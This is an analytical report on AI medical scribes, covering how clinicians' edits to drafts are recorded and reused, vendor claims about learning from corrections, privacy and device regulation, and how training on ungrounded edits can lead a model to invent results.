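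In most of these cases the scribe had the information but left it out, so a system that learns from edits could in principle learn to include similar details next time. However, some additions may reflect a clinician's preference for longer notes, and the study ran for only 28 days after its pilot week, which is too short to show much learning. One of the authors' affiliations is NexusMD.ai, which supplied the scribe.

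The Melbourne clinicians also edited in the opposite direction from those at Irvine, adding 18,140 words and deleting only 2,274. Their drafts were short, with a median of 168 words, and emergency notes have different requirements from clinic notes. A vendor that pooled edits from the two hospitals without recording their source could train its model to write both shorter and longer notes. The amount of editing also partly reflects whether a scribe's default length suits the department, which has little to do with how many errors the scribe makes.

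### Errors that survive editing

All of these records depend on clinicians catching errors. The clearest reason for caution about that comes from a study of hospital summaries, where the AI condenses existing notes instead of a conversation. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) tested a tool built into the Epic health record at NYU Langone Health in New York. The tool summarizes the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that describes a patient's stay.

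For each of 100 admissions, the researchers took two versions of the hospital course, one written by the patient's own physicians and one by the AI. Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) edited them without being told which was which. They had 10 minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to improve each version. Senior hospital physicians then compared the edited versions, also without knowing who had written the originals. Two of them reviewed each pair, giving 200 evaluations.

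To measure editing, Small and colleagues used edit distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another, $D$. They divided it by the length of the longer version so that long and short summaries could be compared:

$$\text{percentage edited} = \frac{D(\text{original},\ \text{edited})}{\max(\text{length of original},\ \text{length of edited})} \times 100$$

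Residents edited 31.5% of the AI versions on average and 44.8% of the physicians' versions. Yet for invented or inaccurate content, reviewers preferred the physician's version in 26.0% of evaluations and the edited AI version in 9.5%, and saw no difference in the rest. Most of the differences were slight, and reviewers attributed many of the AI's errors to awkward language or events in the wrong order. They rated the AI versions as more complete, and overall quality was about the same.

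The text that was edited less had more factual errors in its final version. A hospital that judged the tool only by edit distance would have concluded that the AI drafts were better in every way.

It is less certain why the errors survived. One possible reason is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output and overlook its mistakes. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, William Small, the lead author, warned that AI can lead clinicians to believe that what it shows them is correct. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care has warned that automation bias can affect clinicians who use scribes. But the residents at NYU Langone were not told which drafts came from the AI, so any excess trust must have come from the writing itself, unless they could recognize the AI's drafts by their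 style.

The AI drafts may also have contained more errors from the start. The reviewers saw only edited versions, so the study can't show whether the remaining errors reflect poor editing or a larger number of errors in the drafts. The tool used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, now very old models, and worked from summaries of summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. In a commentary, *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, Subramanian and Rosner (2025) add that the time limits and unfamiliar patients may have made subtle errors harder to spot. A clinician editing a scribe's draft has seen the patient, so may miss a smaller share of errors, but may not have even three minutes to edit in a busy clinic.

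NYU Langone has since linked each fact in the AI's summaries to the note it came from. The links could help readers check for inaccurate statements, but they help less with omissions, because a missing fact has no link.

Even when clinicians edit notes, their edits don't always improve them in ways that matter for care. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes tests of g-AMIE, an experimental AI system that interviewed actors playing patients and wrote notes for a supervising physician. The physicians edited the notes often, in many cases to shorten them, but independent evaluators found no statistically significant improvement in measures such as the appropriateness of the diagnoses or management plans. A system that treated all these edits as corrections would have learned mostly to write shorter notes.

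### What happens to an error nobody corrects

When a clinician signs a note with an error in it, the scribe gets no signal that the note was wrong. A system that compares drafts with final notes may treat the unchanged sentence as approved. Suppose a scribe leaves out the patient's allergy status in 100 drafts and clinicians restore it in 50, close to the rate at which clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study spotted omissions. If the vendor trains the model on the final notes, half of those examples will still lack the allergy status. Adding more notes from equally hurried clinicians won't change that ratio.

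Subramanian and Rosner raise the possibility that clinicians will begin to imitate the AI's habits, including its errors and biases, instead of the AI learning from them. For example, a clinician who once insisted on "possibly diabetic neuropathy" might gradually come to accept "diabetic neuropathy".

Errors can also spread after a clinician signs the note. Sorin and Klang's letter *AI Scribe Safety* (2026), which was not peer reviewed, describes how later notes, referrals, billing codes and other AI tools reuse the contents of a signed note. The next medication list may repeat a wrong dose, and if the note leaves out a patient's breathlessness, the next clinician may never learn that the patient mentioned it. Sorin and Klang want researchers to follow errors from the visit through every later document and record whether anyone corrected them.

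Copying was a problem in health records long before AI scribes, and scribes may reduce the copying of old text into new notes. At Inova, Kashiouris and colleagues found copied content in 9.4% of AI-assisted notes and 18.3% of conventional ones. A clinician who has a draft based on the current visit has less reason to paste in text from an earlier one. However, clinicians chose which visits to record, and those visits may have needed less copying anyway. The figures also don't measure how often a scribe's errors are copied from AI-assisted notes into later ones.

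A scribe that reads the patient's chart can copy an old error into a new note even when the new recording is clear. Suppose a clinician misses a wrong dose in January's note. In March, the recording contains the right dose, but the scribe copies the wrong one from January's note, and the clinician corrects the draft. Unless someone also corrects January's note, the scribe may copy the wrong dose again in May. A study of recurrence would count that as a failed correction. To prevent it, someone has to correct the old note or the scribe has to give the newer one priority; retraining the speech recogniser or adding a dictionary entry would not help.

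## What clinicians say about repeated errors

Clinicians who correct the same drug name every week know that the error keeps recurring, even if no researcher has enough of their notes to see the pattern. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed clinicians who use AI scribes, collected their forum posts and read the comments they typed into the software. Clinicians describe repeatedly making the same kinds of edit and explain why it bothers them. But none of these studies follows a particular corrected error into the same clinician's later drafts, so none can show whether correcting an error stopped it from recurring.

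### Repeated editing at Irvine

Guo and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians at Irvine in January and February 2026, 27 of whom had used Abridge's scribe in more than 50 visits, enough to notice a pattern. The clinicians described misspellings of less common drugs, including chemotherapy infusions. They also described missing negatives, such as symptoms the patient had denied, and one said these were what they usually added when editing a patient's history. A specialist complained that after a question about black stool, the draft would say "black stool" when it should say that the patient denies melena, the medical term. That edit corrects both the meaning and the style, so a system that learned only to swap the everyday term for the medical one would still record a symptom the patient doesn't have.

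Much of the repeated work had little to do with errors. Seventeen clinicians talked about correcting facts, misheard words or statements attributed to the wrong person, while 26 talked about making drafts more professional or quicker to read. Omissions came under a separate theme, completeness and specialty detail, which 25 raised. The interview method partly shaped these numbers. The researchers showed participants sample edits of five kinds identified in earlier work and asked the reasons for them, which is a good way to learn why clinicians make an edit but steers them towards those five kinds. Two of the paper's authors also appear to have been interviewed.

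Guo and colleagues recommend "controlled learning from prior edits", along with reusable templates and a way to give the scribe further instructions, to reduce repetitive rewriting and correction. They say many edits reflect personal preferences, so the recommendation is at least as much about preferences as errors. The idea of learning from edits also seems to be their own. The clinicians they quote asked for better defaults and more control, including an updated medication library, length settings, and a way to re-prompt the scribe as they would ChatGPT. One expected to make fewer corrections if the scribe hedged by default, which wouldn't require it to learn from edits.

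The recommendation implies that in early 2026, experienced users of Abridge's scribe were still making enough repetitive edits for the researchers to want a remedy. It doesn't establish that the scribe ignores edits, because the researchers did not inspect the software or compare a clinician's earlier drafts with later ones. Abridge might have been using edits to train new models, but too slowly for clinicians to notice. Or the product might have had settings that these clinicians didn't know about. That is plausible, because interviewees described their training as generic, and one said that people had to rely on trial and error.

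### Upgrades that reach every user

Some physicians have seen recurring problems lessen. For *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*, Shah, Crowell and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 physicians at Stanford in March and April 2024 about Nuance's DAX Copilot, which the physicians had first used in a pilot that began in November 2023. Several noticed that the drafts had become less colloquial. One said that since a recent upgrade the scribe was better at not listing the same diagnoses repeatedly. Another said that it was poor at grouping information by medical problem at first but had improved a little.

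The physicians mostly credited upgrades, and they were probably right. A physician who never deleted a duplicate diagnosis gets the same improvement as a colleague who deleted them from a hundred notes, though the colleague may feel that her edits caused it. Nuance could have learned about the duplicates from complaints or its own testing, or switched to a model that happened to repeat itself less. It could also have trained on edits pooled from many customers, but the colleague's hundred notes would have been a tiny part of that data, and she would almost certainly have received the same upgrade without them.

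If a scribe were learning from individuals, its drafts would improve at different times for different people, soon after each began making a correction. Where tastes differ, the drafts would also diverge, becoming plainer for physicians who kept restoring plain language and more formal for those who kept formalising it. The Stanford interviews instead describe a shift in one direction, toward more formal language. A physician who welcomed this change said that it sometimes went too far and that they would adjust the language when they cared enough, so the upgrade had replaced one recurring edit with another.

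Clinicians deciding whether to spend time teaching the scribe have reason to care whether an error stopped because of a correction or an upgrade. So do hospitals counting on their clinicians' edits to improve the product, though the cause makes no difference to patients.

### What became of reported errors

Some scribes let clinicians report problems in written comments, which, unlike edits, can state what was wrong. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed the comments that physicians at a large US hospital system typed into Abridge's app between June 2024 and October 2025. In that time, 470 physicians used the scribe for 50,123 visits and commented on 467 of those visits (0.93%).

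Most errors probably went unreported, since physicians at the University of California, Davis, found omissions in 18% of the drafts they rated. In Dai and colleagues' data, 415 of the 470 physicians never left a comment, and one physician wrote 151 comments, almost a third of the total. The researchers point out that physicians who left no comments may still have had concerns, because many will correct an error without reporting it.

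The comments are the closest thing in these studies to a record of repeated complaints. After removing comments unrelated to safety, Dai and colleagues used software to group the rest by meaning. The largest group, with 72 comments, concerned medication errors such as misspelled names and wrong doses. Another 67 concerned sleep medicine, where drafts left out patients' symptoms and the sleep centre's phone number. The researchers attribute this group to one sleep specialist who wrote in often, but at least one other physician must have contributed, because a group of 13 sleep comments remained when they limited each physician to ten comments and repeated the analysis.

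A sleep centre's phone number is presumably the same for every patient, so its omission is one of the easiest to fix, with a single line in a template. If reporting the omission had fixed it promptly, the specialist would have had little reason to keep reporting it. However, the paper doesn't include the dates of these comments or a count of those that mentioned the phone number. The specialist could have sent most of them in a few weeks, before anyone had time to act.

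The data also include a possible example of an error that stopped. In 22 comments, the writer praised the scribe for getting the "s" right in "restless legs syndrome". People rarely praise a spelling unless they have seen it wrong before. Perhaps an earlier complaint or a software update had fixed it. Or the scribe may have switched between "leg" and "legs", and someone praised the correct drafts to encourage more of them. The paper doesn't report who wrote the praise or whether complaints preceded it. Anyone with the drafts could find out by sorting every mention of the syndrome by date and comparing the error rate before and after the first complaint.

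Dai and colleagues looked at when comments arrived as each physician used the tool, and saw no strong tendency for them to come early or late. If reporting an error reliably stopped it, comments might become less frequent over time. This is weak evidence that reporting errors didn't help, though, because the comments included praise and new problems as well as old ones.

The paper doesn't report whether Abridge or the hospital acted on any of the feedback. The researchers wanted to build a system that would flag safety problems as they arise, and they tested whether a language model, GPT-4o, could summarise the comments. It did reasonably well, but one summary gave "Ziopatch" as an example of a misspelled drug name, when the Zio patch is a wearable heart monitor. A vendor that used summaries like this to update a drug list would need someone to check them first.

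*The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (Cresswell, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 pilot in the English National Health Service. Clinicians repeatedly wanted to adjust the prompts that controlled what the scribe wrote. A supplier said the healthcare organisation would not let them, because it had not approved what the changed prompts would put into patients' letters. For the scribe built into the health record, the supplier had to validate and test each change, since the same templates had to work in several settings. The caution is reasonable, but it meant that a clinician could identify a recurring fault, know roughly how to fix it and still see it in the next clinic. Some primary care staff stopped using the built-in scribe before the pilot ended, largely because of its limited functions, its inaccuracies and the difficulty of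 changing prompts and templates.

### Complaints without a denominator

Forum posts cover more products and workplaces than interviews at any single hospital. Atiku and colleagues analysed 2,267 passages from 162 Reddit threads posted between 2023 and 2025, about two-thirds of them from 2025. One contributor said DAX often confused male and female patients, so they had to check every "he" and "she" in the note. Another still reviewed every note for mistakes, missing details and dates the scribe had not captured. A third said switching to a more concise setting produced sentence fragments and formatting that kept changing. Other accounts were more positive. One contributor had never seen or heard of invented content in their system, and another credited the vendor with gradually improving the format of the patient's history.

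Words such as "often" and "still" suggest that errors persisted despite correction, but they are weak evidence. The researchers lightly paraphrased or blended the quotations to stop readers from tracing posts to their writers, so the exact wording may not be the contributor's. Their search also favoured posts about problems. Of its 93 search phrases, 80 paired a product's name with a word such as "error", "wrong" or "omitted", and none mentioned learning or improvement. The search was therefore less likely to find a post saying that a scribe had started applying a clinician's correction.

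Even when clinicians remember a scribe's errors accurately, their accounts leave out how often it got the same thing right. A clinician who corrects "Olympic" to "Ozempic" three times in a month might say that the scribe keeps getting the name wrong, whether the drug came up at three visits or at 40. Clinicians have no reason to notice a correct drug name, so few could recall how often that happened. Surveys have the same weakness unless researchers ask about specific errors and check the answers against drafts.

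All 17 family physicians in a Toronto-area study described the burden of fixing transcription errors. For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) shadowed five of them at work and had the other 12 talk through a typical visit. Transcription errors and manual edits were two of the topics that came up most, but the researchers were studying how scribes affect communication, so they did not analyse which errors returned. The findings therefore don't show whether the physicians were fixing the same errors repeatedly or new ones.

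Inconsistent errors make it even harder for clinicians to judge whether their corrections had any effect. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Meijer and de Jong (2026) describe their Amsterdam hospital's early use of the scribe built into the Epic health record. It once transcribed pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, as "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care. It turned the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient reported no fun. At other times it transcribed medications perfectly. A cardiologist who corrected "plantenzorg" on Monday and saw "pantoprazole" on Tuesday could easily conclude that the scribe had learned from the correction.

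Meijer and de Jong warn that readers can overlook a scribe's mistakes because the mistakes are so unexpected, and they advise reading every line before signing. They do not discuss whether corrections carry over, but their warning helps explain why repetition matters. An error that returns at every visit is tiresome, but the clinician knows to look for it. A correction that works most of the time could be more dangerous in one respect, because the clinician may stop checking for an error that still returns occasionally. None of these studies tested this, and fewer errors would usually be worth the risk.

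### Speaking for the scribe

Drafts can also improve because clinicians change how they work. In *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit*, one senior doctor expected both to adjust: "The AI has to learn you and you have to learn the AI." There is much better evidence that clinicians adapt to the AI than that the AI adapts to them.

Many clinicians have begun to speak with the scribe in mind. At Irvine, a clinician whose patient points to a rash says aloud that it is on the right arm. Another names each step of a rectal examination while doing it, and others use standard phrases such as "lungs are clear". Some summarise the visit at the end or go through the plan one problem at a time. A Stanford physician recorded a one-line introduction to each patient before entering the room, because the scribe otherwise got the pronouns wrong and correcting them afterwards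 was harder.

These habits change the transcript but not the model. A clinician who used to type "right arm" into the draft after the visit may now say it aloud during the visit, notice that the omission has stopped, and assume that her edits taught the scribe. If she forgets to say it one busy morning, the omission will return. With the patient's permission and a saved recording, she could check by running an old visit through the scribe again. If the side is still missing from the new draft, the omission stopped because she began saying the side aloud.

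Speaking aloud helps most with information that the microphone would otherwise miss. Fourteen of the 17 Toronto physicians said that scribes left out implicit information, such as what a gesture referred to. Speaking aloud should help much less with a misheard drug name, because the clinician has already said the name. Repeating things may help when the patient's story changes during the visit. Some Irvine clinicians said that a draft might keep the earlier version, even after the patient had corrected it aloud, unless they explicitly restated the later one.

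Cresswell and colleagues' interviewees worried that these habits made them talk "like a parrot". One general practitioner described announcing each action as if to a ghost in the room and becoming more robotic as a result. The researchers also observed a hospital clinician who sounded somewhat mechanical when addressing patient and scribe together. However, ten of the Toronto physicians said that explaining their reasoning aloud helped patients to understand it. The effect may depend partly on the words clinicians choose. Guo and colleagues warn that medical jargon, spoken to get a better note, could confuse patients. They call for studies of whether speaking for the record works, which these interviews could not test.

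Clinicians can also learn to instruct the scribe better. For *Listening to the note*, Van Tiem, Cramer and Iverson (2026) interviewed 24 clinicians at an academic medical centre in Iowa, who described the new work of adapting the scribe's text to local conventions and to its readers. The study suggests that tailored prompts, better introductory training and support from colleagues may reduce the need for revision. A Reddit contributor credited their group's success with the tool to informatics specialists who had taught them to use it well.

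Other clinicians work around a recurring error by using less of the draft. Guo and colleagues found that people often either edited heavily or kept the scribe only for the sections they trusted, and one Reddit contributor used it mainly for the patient's history and completed the rest in Epic. This saves effort, but a clinician who stops using the scribe for treatment plans because it keeps getting doses wrong also stops correcting the doses, so a system designed to learn from her edits no longer receives those corrections.

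## What vendors say they do with corrections, and what contracts and rules allow

As of October 2026, several AI scribe vendors document a way to apply a correction, such as a drug name, to later notes, but the clinician usually has to do something besides edit the note. Others claim that their products learn from every edit. A documented function shows only that a correction can affect later drafts, since a vendor can describe the function accurately without counting how often the error returns.

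### Dragon Copilot and its dictation ancestor

Dragon Copilot is Microsoft's successor to DAX Copilot, the scribe that the Stanford physicians used. Microsoft's *Transparency whitepaper* describes three ways to customise notes: templates, saved prompts and style preferences. The clinician has to set up each one. Microsoft's *Use AI to enhance your notes* describes a function that rewrites a draft in the clinician's preferred format and lets her restore the earlier version. These tools mostly affect layout and wording, though a saved prompt could tell the model to write "Ozempic" rather than "Olympic" in a list of medicines.

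Adding a drug name to Dragon Copilot's custom vocabulary may not correct it in notes drafted from recorded visits. According to an unofficial copy of Microsoft's guide for administrators, vocabulary entries apply to dictation and not to ambient recording. Microsoft's *Add words/phrases to the Dragon Copilot vocabulary* is consistent with this. It tells users to type the word, list other ways of saying it and, if they want to record the pronunciation, turn on the dictation microphone first. A clinician who adds "Ozempic" may therefore see it spelled correctly when she dictates but still find "Olympic" in drafts of her recorded visits. Commure, by contrast, says its dictionary applies to future recordings.

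Dictation software had personal vocabularies long before AI scribes existed. Users of Nuance's Dragon could add words one at a time or have the program analyse their own documents, as Nuance's *About adding words and phrases to your vocabulary* explains. Microsoft, which now owns Nuance, lets users of the older Dragon Medical One keep their vocabulary and training audio in Dragon Copilot. It also retains dictated speech and text for 180 days to adapt recognition to each user, according to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Dragon Copilot*. Neither document includes a measurement of how many errors this adaptation prevented. Corrections are also easier to interpret in dictation, because the text should match one person's speech word for word. Typing "Ozempic" over "Olympic" therefore shows which word was spoken. A sentence drafted by an AI scribe may paraphrase several remarks by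 two people, so a corrected word may not match anything either of them said.

Microsoft also says in the whitepaper that the language model's context comes from the specific note and that data from other sessions is not allowed. The statement appears in a list of safeguards for prompts, so it may not describe how the software writes the first draft. If it does, Dragon Copilot can't consult the clinician's corrections to earlier notes, although her saved preferences could still reach the model. The restriction makes sense for privacy, because supplying one patient's note while drafting another's could copy details between their records.

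In its guidelines for DAX Copilot, Nuance warned that it was difficult to predict how the AI would perform with a customised template in every scenario, and advised clinicians to review the results. The reseller eDist reports in *Dragon Copilot 5.0 Is Here* that the software can now help clinicians build a template from an example document. A clinician could use a corrected note as the example, but she would have to start the process herself.

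### Reporting a misspelling to Abridge

Abridge lets clinicians choose between concise and comprehensive notes, and between bullet points and paragraphs. These choices apply to all future notes but not existing ones, according to Abridge's *Update Note Section Settings*.

Abridge has a separate procedure for misspelled words. Its *Report a Spelling Error in a Generated Note* tells clinicians to open the note in the web editor, give it a star rating and type both the wrong and the right spelling into the feedback box. Abridge says its team reviews all feedback and spelling corrections improve the accuracy of future notes. It doesn't say how long that takes, or whether the corrections improve everyone's notes or only those of the clinician who reported the error. Asking for a separate report suggests that fixing the spelling in the note may not be enough to correct future notes, though Abridge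 doesn't say so.

In March 2026, Abridge added a way to edit a note by written instruction. Troup and Asawa (2026), in *From Ambient AI to Clinician-Directed Intelligence*, give the example of a clinician asking for a shorter assessment that spells out the possible diagnoses. They describe changes to the note on the screen but don't mention applying an instruction to later notes, so clinicians may have to repeat their requests for each note.

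Abridge's website also advertises editing tools that "adapt to clinician preferences". That could mean that the tools follow a clinician's settings or written instructions, or that they learn from her edits. None of the eight help articles listed in Abridge's *Note Types and Settings* has a title about learning from edits. Abridge has researched how to train models on clinicians' edits, but that doesn't show that its product applies a clinician's edits to her later drafts.

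### Products that claim to learn

EverHealth, a smaller vendor, gives the clearest description of automatic learning. In a July 2026 help page, it says that its scribe learns from a clinician's edits and applies them to her next notes, without affecting her colleagues' notes. The company expects the drafts to read noticeably more like her own notes by the fifth or sixth visit.

All of EverHealth's examples concern format, such as restructuring a section or using bullet points in the plan. EverHealth doesn't explain how the software distinguishes a preference from a correction to one patient's facts, so it is unclear whether changing "Olympic" to "Ozempic" would have any lasting effect. The product also accepts standing instructions in plain language, which seem a safer way to correct a drug name because the clinician states exactly what she wants.

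Freed, another scribe, offers account-wide preferences, such as whether to write "patient" or "client". Freed's *How to manage note preferences* mentions a button to reset "Personalization", which implies that the product stores something about each user. A reset might remove an unwanted pattern the software had learned, but it might also erase anything useful.

DeepScribe goes further in its marketing, saying that its product "absorbs every tweak, edit, or change" and applies it to future notes. Some edits, such as a corrected blood pressure reading, apply to only one patient, so the software presumably selects which edits to reuse. Buyers can learn little from the claim about which ones it keeps.

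Claire Dave of S10.AI makes a similar claim in *How AI Scribes Learn from Physician Edits*. She writes that the company's scribe compares each draft with the approved note and learns the physician's style and reasoning. She attributes this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which would normally change a model's weights, but also says that what the scribe learns stays within the physician's profile or practice. Both could be true if the company trains a separate adjustment to the model for each customer, but Dave doesn't describe one. She also claims 99.9% accuracy, but gives no data to support that figure or her claim that the scribe learns.

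Independent testing gives reason to doubt claims of near-perfect accuracy. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) tested six scribes used in primary care on recordings of four simulated visits. All six produced good to excellent notes, but none was consistently free of errors. The researchers did not name the products, so readers can't use the results to check any one vendor's figures.

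The table applies the documented functions to the running example. The last column is an inference, since none of these vendors has published a test of it.

| Scribe | Documented way to change later drafts | Would it stop "Olympic" from returning? |
|---|---|---|
| Dragon Copilot | Saved prompts, templates and style preferences; vocabulary entries for dictation | Perhaps, with a saved prompt; a vocabulary entry would not help with recorded visits |
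| Abridge | Style settings; a spelling report to the company | Perhaps, once staff act on the report |
| Commure | A dictionary entry | Usually, if the recogniser makes the same mistake each time |
| EverHealth | Edits to earlier drafts; standing instructions | Perhaps, more plausibly with an instruction than with an edit |
| Freed | Account-wide preferences | Not with a preference such as "patient" or "client" |

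### Edits made after the note leaves the scribe

A product that learns from edits can still miss those that clinicians make in the health record. In the workflow Nuance (2024) described for DAX Copilot, the software saved any changes the clinician made in its own apps, but the clinician finalised the note in the health record.

Closer integration can solve this. In an unofficial copy of its privacy white paper, Microsoft says it collects both the clinician's changes and the signed note. According to an unofficial copy of its release notes, Dragon Copilot also updates its session once the clinician signs the note in the health record. A hospital would still need to check that its own setup sends back the final wording as well as the fact that the note was signed, particularly if clinicians paste the note into the record.

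Many scribes may lack a connection like this. Most of the six products that Ha and colleagues tested could be launched from common record systems but had limited ability to exchange data with them. Tandem's scribe records when a clinician transfers a note, according to Sanmark and colleagues, so the company could at least identify which drafts reached the health record unedited. To learn from corrections made in the record itself, the company would need extra work from the hospital and its record vendor, and the hospital's contract would have to allow it.

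### Who may reuse an edit

An edited note is part of a patient's record, so a vendor needs permission to use it for anything beyond providing the service. Public privacy policies often leave this to the contract. Under Abridge's *Privacy Policy*, the company's customer agreements exclusively govern the data that hospitals and clinicians put into its service. Nabla's *Terms and Conditions of Sale and Use* are likewise only part of a contract that includes a separate data agreement. Two hospitals with the same scribe could therefore have agreed to different uses of their clinicians' edits, and a clinician may have to ask her hospital which uses it allows.

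In the United States, the main law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). A scribe's vendor usually acts as the hospital's "business associate", which means it may use identifiable patient information only as the law and its agreement with the hospital allow. HIPAA doesn't restrict properly de-identified information. A vendor can de-identify notes by removing 18 listed kinds of identifier, such as names and telephone numbers, or by having an expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. But de-identifying notes is itself a use of patient information, so the agreement has to permit it.

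The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous information, from which nobody could reasonably identify a person. If the vendor replaces names with codes and someone keeps the key, the data is only pseudonymised and remains personal data for anyone who can link it back to the patient. The hospital normally decides how the vendor may use patient data. A vendor that wants to train models on it for its own purposes needs its own legal basis, and the GDPR gives health data extra protection.

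According to Microsoft's documents on Dragon Copilot, the company sends selected recordings, transcripts, notes and corrections to a research environment, anonymises them within 90 days and trains its models only on the anonymised data. It says this process meets the American and European standards. Microsoft could also use the recordings to retrain the speech recogniser on errors like "Olympic".

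The same copy of the white paper lists research environments for customers in the United States and the EU but none for Canada or the United Kingdom. Corrections made in those two countries may therefore not feed into training, though Microsoft doesn't say so. Microsoft's documents are also inconsistent about anonymisation. In its FAQ, Microsoft says it de-identifies "or pseudonymizes" data used to improve its models, which is a weaker promise than anonymising all of it. The wording may just be loose, but a European hospital should ask which is right.

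De-identification also changes the text a model is trained on. In *How Microsoft Dragon Copilot Uses The Azure Health Data Services De-Identification Service* (2025), a Microsoft employee posting as leakassab explains that the software replaces names with realistic substitutes and shifts dates by a random amount. This would replace a corrected patient name but should leave a corrected drug name unchanged.

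Heidi takes a stricter position, saying in its *Privacy Policy* that it uses no patient data to train, develop or improve its AI models. If this is true, pooled training on clinicians' edited notes can't explain why an error stops recurring, though the product could still store a clinician's preferences. Heidi also says that a customer's agreement overrides the policy where the two conflict, so this promise depends partly on the contract.

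Storing a correction for one clinician raises fewer legal problems than pooling corrections for training, because the vendor uses it to provide the service the hospital bought. The stored form still matters, because a saved extract from the note might contain patient information, while a general rule about a drug name does not.

Contracts can also restrict what the hospital does with corrections. In its product terms, Microsoft forbids customers to use data from Dragon Copilot to create, train or improve a competing product. A hospital that switches to another AI scribe may therefore be unable to train it on years of drafts and corrections from the old one, and clinicians might have to teach the new product from the beginning.

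### Rules for software that changes after release

An AI scribe that learns from corrections changes after the hospital buys it. Regulators care about such changes in medical devices because the version in use may no longer be the one they allowed onto the market. Whether a scribe counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do.

Sanmark and colleagues report that Tandem's scribe is a class I medical device in the EU, the lowest risk class. Manufacturers usually certify class I software themselves, without an outside body approving each release, but they have to manage its risks and take account of design changes. Tandem requires clinicians to review a note for a minimum period before transferring it, and site managers can monitor how often clinicians edit notes. These safeguards help people catch errors, but they don't make the software retain corrections, and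 the device rules don't require it to.

AI scribes in the US generally fall outside medical device rules. Microsoft says it does not intend Dragon Copilot to be a medical device. But a scribe's status could change as vendors add functions. Troup and Asawa describe adding clinical decision support to Abridge, with answers based on medical references and the patient's visit. US law exempts some decision support from device regulation, partly on the condition that clinicians can check the basis for its recommendations. Other kinds can count as devices.

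If a scribe or one of its functions were classed as a medical device, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would normally have to review any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Frequent retraining would be impractical if every retrained model needed review. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act instead lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan. Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe the planned changes, explain how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time.

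For example, a plan might let a company retrain its speech recogniser every three months on corrected drug names. The company could release the new version only if it made fewer errors with those names and no more errors elsewhere. Adding treatment advice would fall outside the plan. The FDA's guidance also allows for changes that differ between sites or users, so a scribe that adapted to each clinician could qualify in principle, but it would be harder to test because every clinician might have a slightly different version.

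For scribes outside the device rules, the vendor decides how to test an update. Microsoft says it deploys a new model for Dragon Copilot after a successful A/B test against the existing one. Such a test can show that the new model is better on average but miss a problem that affects few clinicians. Suppose an update cuts the number of errors from 1,000 to 900 across a large set of test visits but brings back ten that clinicians had got fixed. The update would pass, and those clinicians would have to make the same corrections again. A vendor could prevent this by keeping the recording behind each fixed error, where its contracts allow, and checking that every new model still gets those recordings right.

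## Experiments that train models on clinicians' edits

A few research teams have trained models on edits to clinical text, and these models generally write drafts closer to what clinicians would sign. But in the most detailed of these experiments, Jeong and colleagues found that the drafts can become less accurate, because many edits contain facts that weren't available in the model's input.

### Where the 45% estimate comes from

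Jeong and colleagues drew their 30,000 scribe visits from more than 50 specialties at several US institutions between 2023 and 2026. They studied only the assessment and plan, the section of a note that gives the diagnosis and next steps.

The estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained an ungrounded edit comes from multiplying two percentages. A language model flagged 57% of the notes, then one of the paper's authors reviewed 20 visits and judged 80% of them to be true positives, which gives 45.6%.

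Because the sample was only 20 visits, the 95% interval for the 80% figure runs from about 56% to 94%, so the estimate could reasonably be anywhere from 32% to 54%. The estimate also leaves out ungrounded edits that the language model missed, which would raise it. Clinicians may not say all of their reasoning aloud, so ungrounded edits could be more common in the assessment and plan than in, for example, the patient's history. Even the low end of the range would be a serious problem for a vendor that trains on every edit.

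### Sorting edits by reason

A final note can differ from its draft in dozens of places, so the researchers needed a way to separate one edit from another. They defined an atomic edit as the smallest change in the text that a single reason explains. If a clinician replaces "Olympic" with "Ozempic" in three places, that is one atomic edit, and adding the dose would be a second. The definition would also suit a study of whether corrected errors recur, because it groups changes by their cause.

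Jeong and colleagues then labelled each atomic edit as clinical if it changed the medical content, or non-clinical if it changed only the format or style. A clinical edit may fix a wrong fact, add something missing, cut an inessential detail, make a term more specific ("antibiotics" to "vancomycin") or change how certain a statement sounds. They also labelled each clinical edit as grounded or ungrounded, and every edit as personal or global (one that most clinicians would make).

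These distinctions can overlap. For example, changing "due to" to "likely due to" alters the clinical content, but it may also reflect how cautiously one clinician likes to write.

An ungrounded edit is often correct, because the clinician has examined the patient and read the chart, while the model has only a transcript. Such edits become a problem when a vendor uses the edited note as an example of what the model should have written.

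### How a correct edit can teach a model to invent results

Suppose the woman who takes Ozempic comes back for a check-up. The clinician's screen shows that her latest HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months, was 7.4%, but nobody mentions it. The draft note reads "Type 2 diabetes. Continue Ozempic." The clinician adds "HbA1c 7.4%", which makes the note more useful. As a training example, however, the edited note is paired with a transcript that doesn't contain the test result.

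Now suppose the vendor trains on 1,000 similar visits, and clinicians added an unspoken HbA1c result in 600 of them. Let $q$ be the probability that the model writes a result after a transcript like this. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the examples:

$$L(q) = -0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest at $q = 0.6$, so the model learns to add a result about 60% of the time. It can't learn which result to add, because nothing in the transcript determines the number. At best, it learns how common each value was in the training notes. If the most common value was 7.1% and only 5% of patients had it, a model that always used 7.1% would be wrong for the other 95%.

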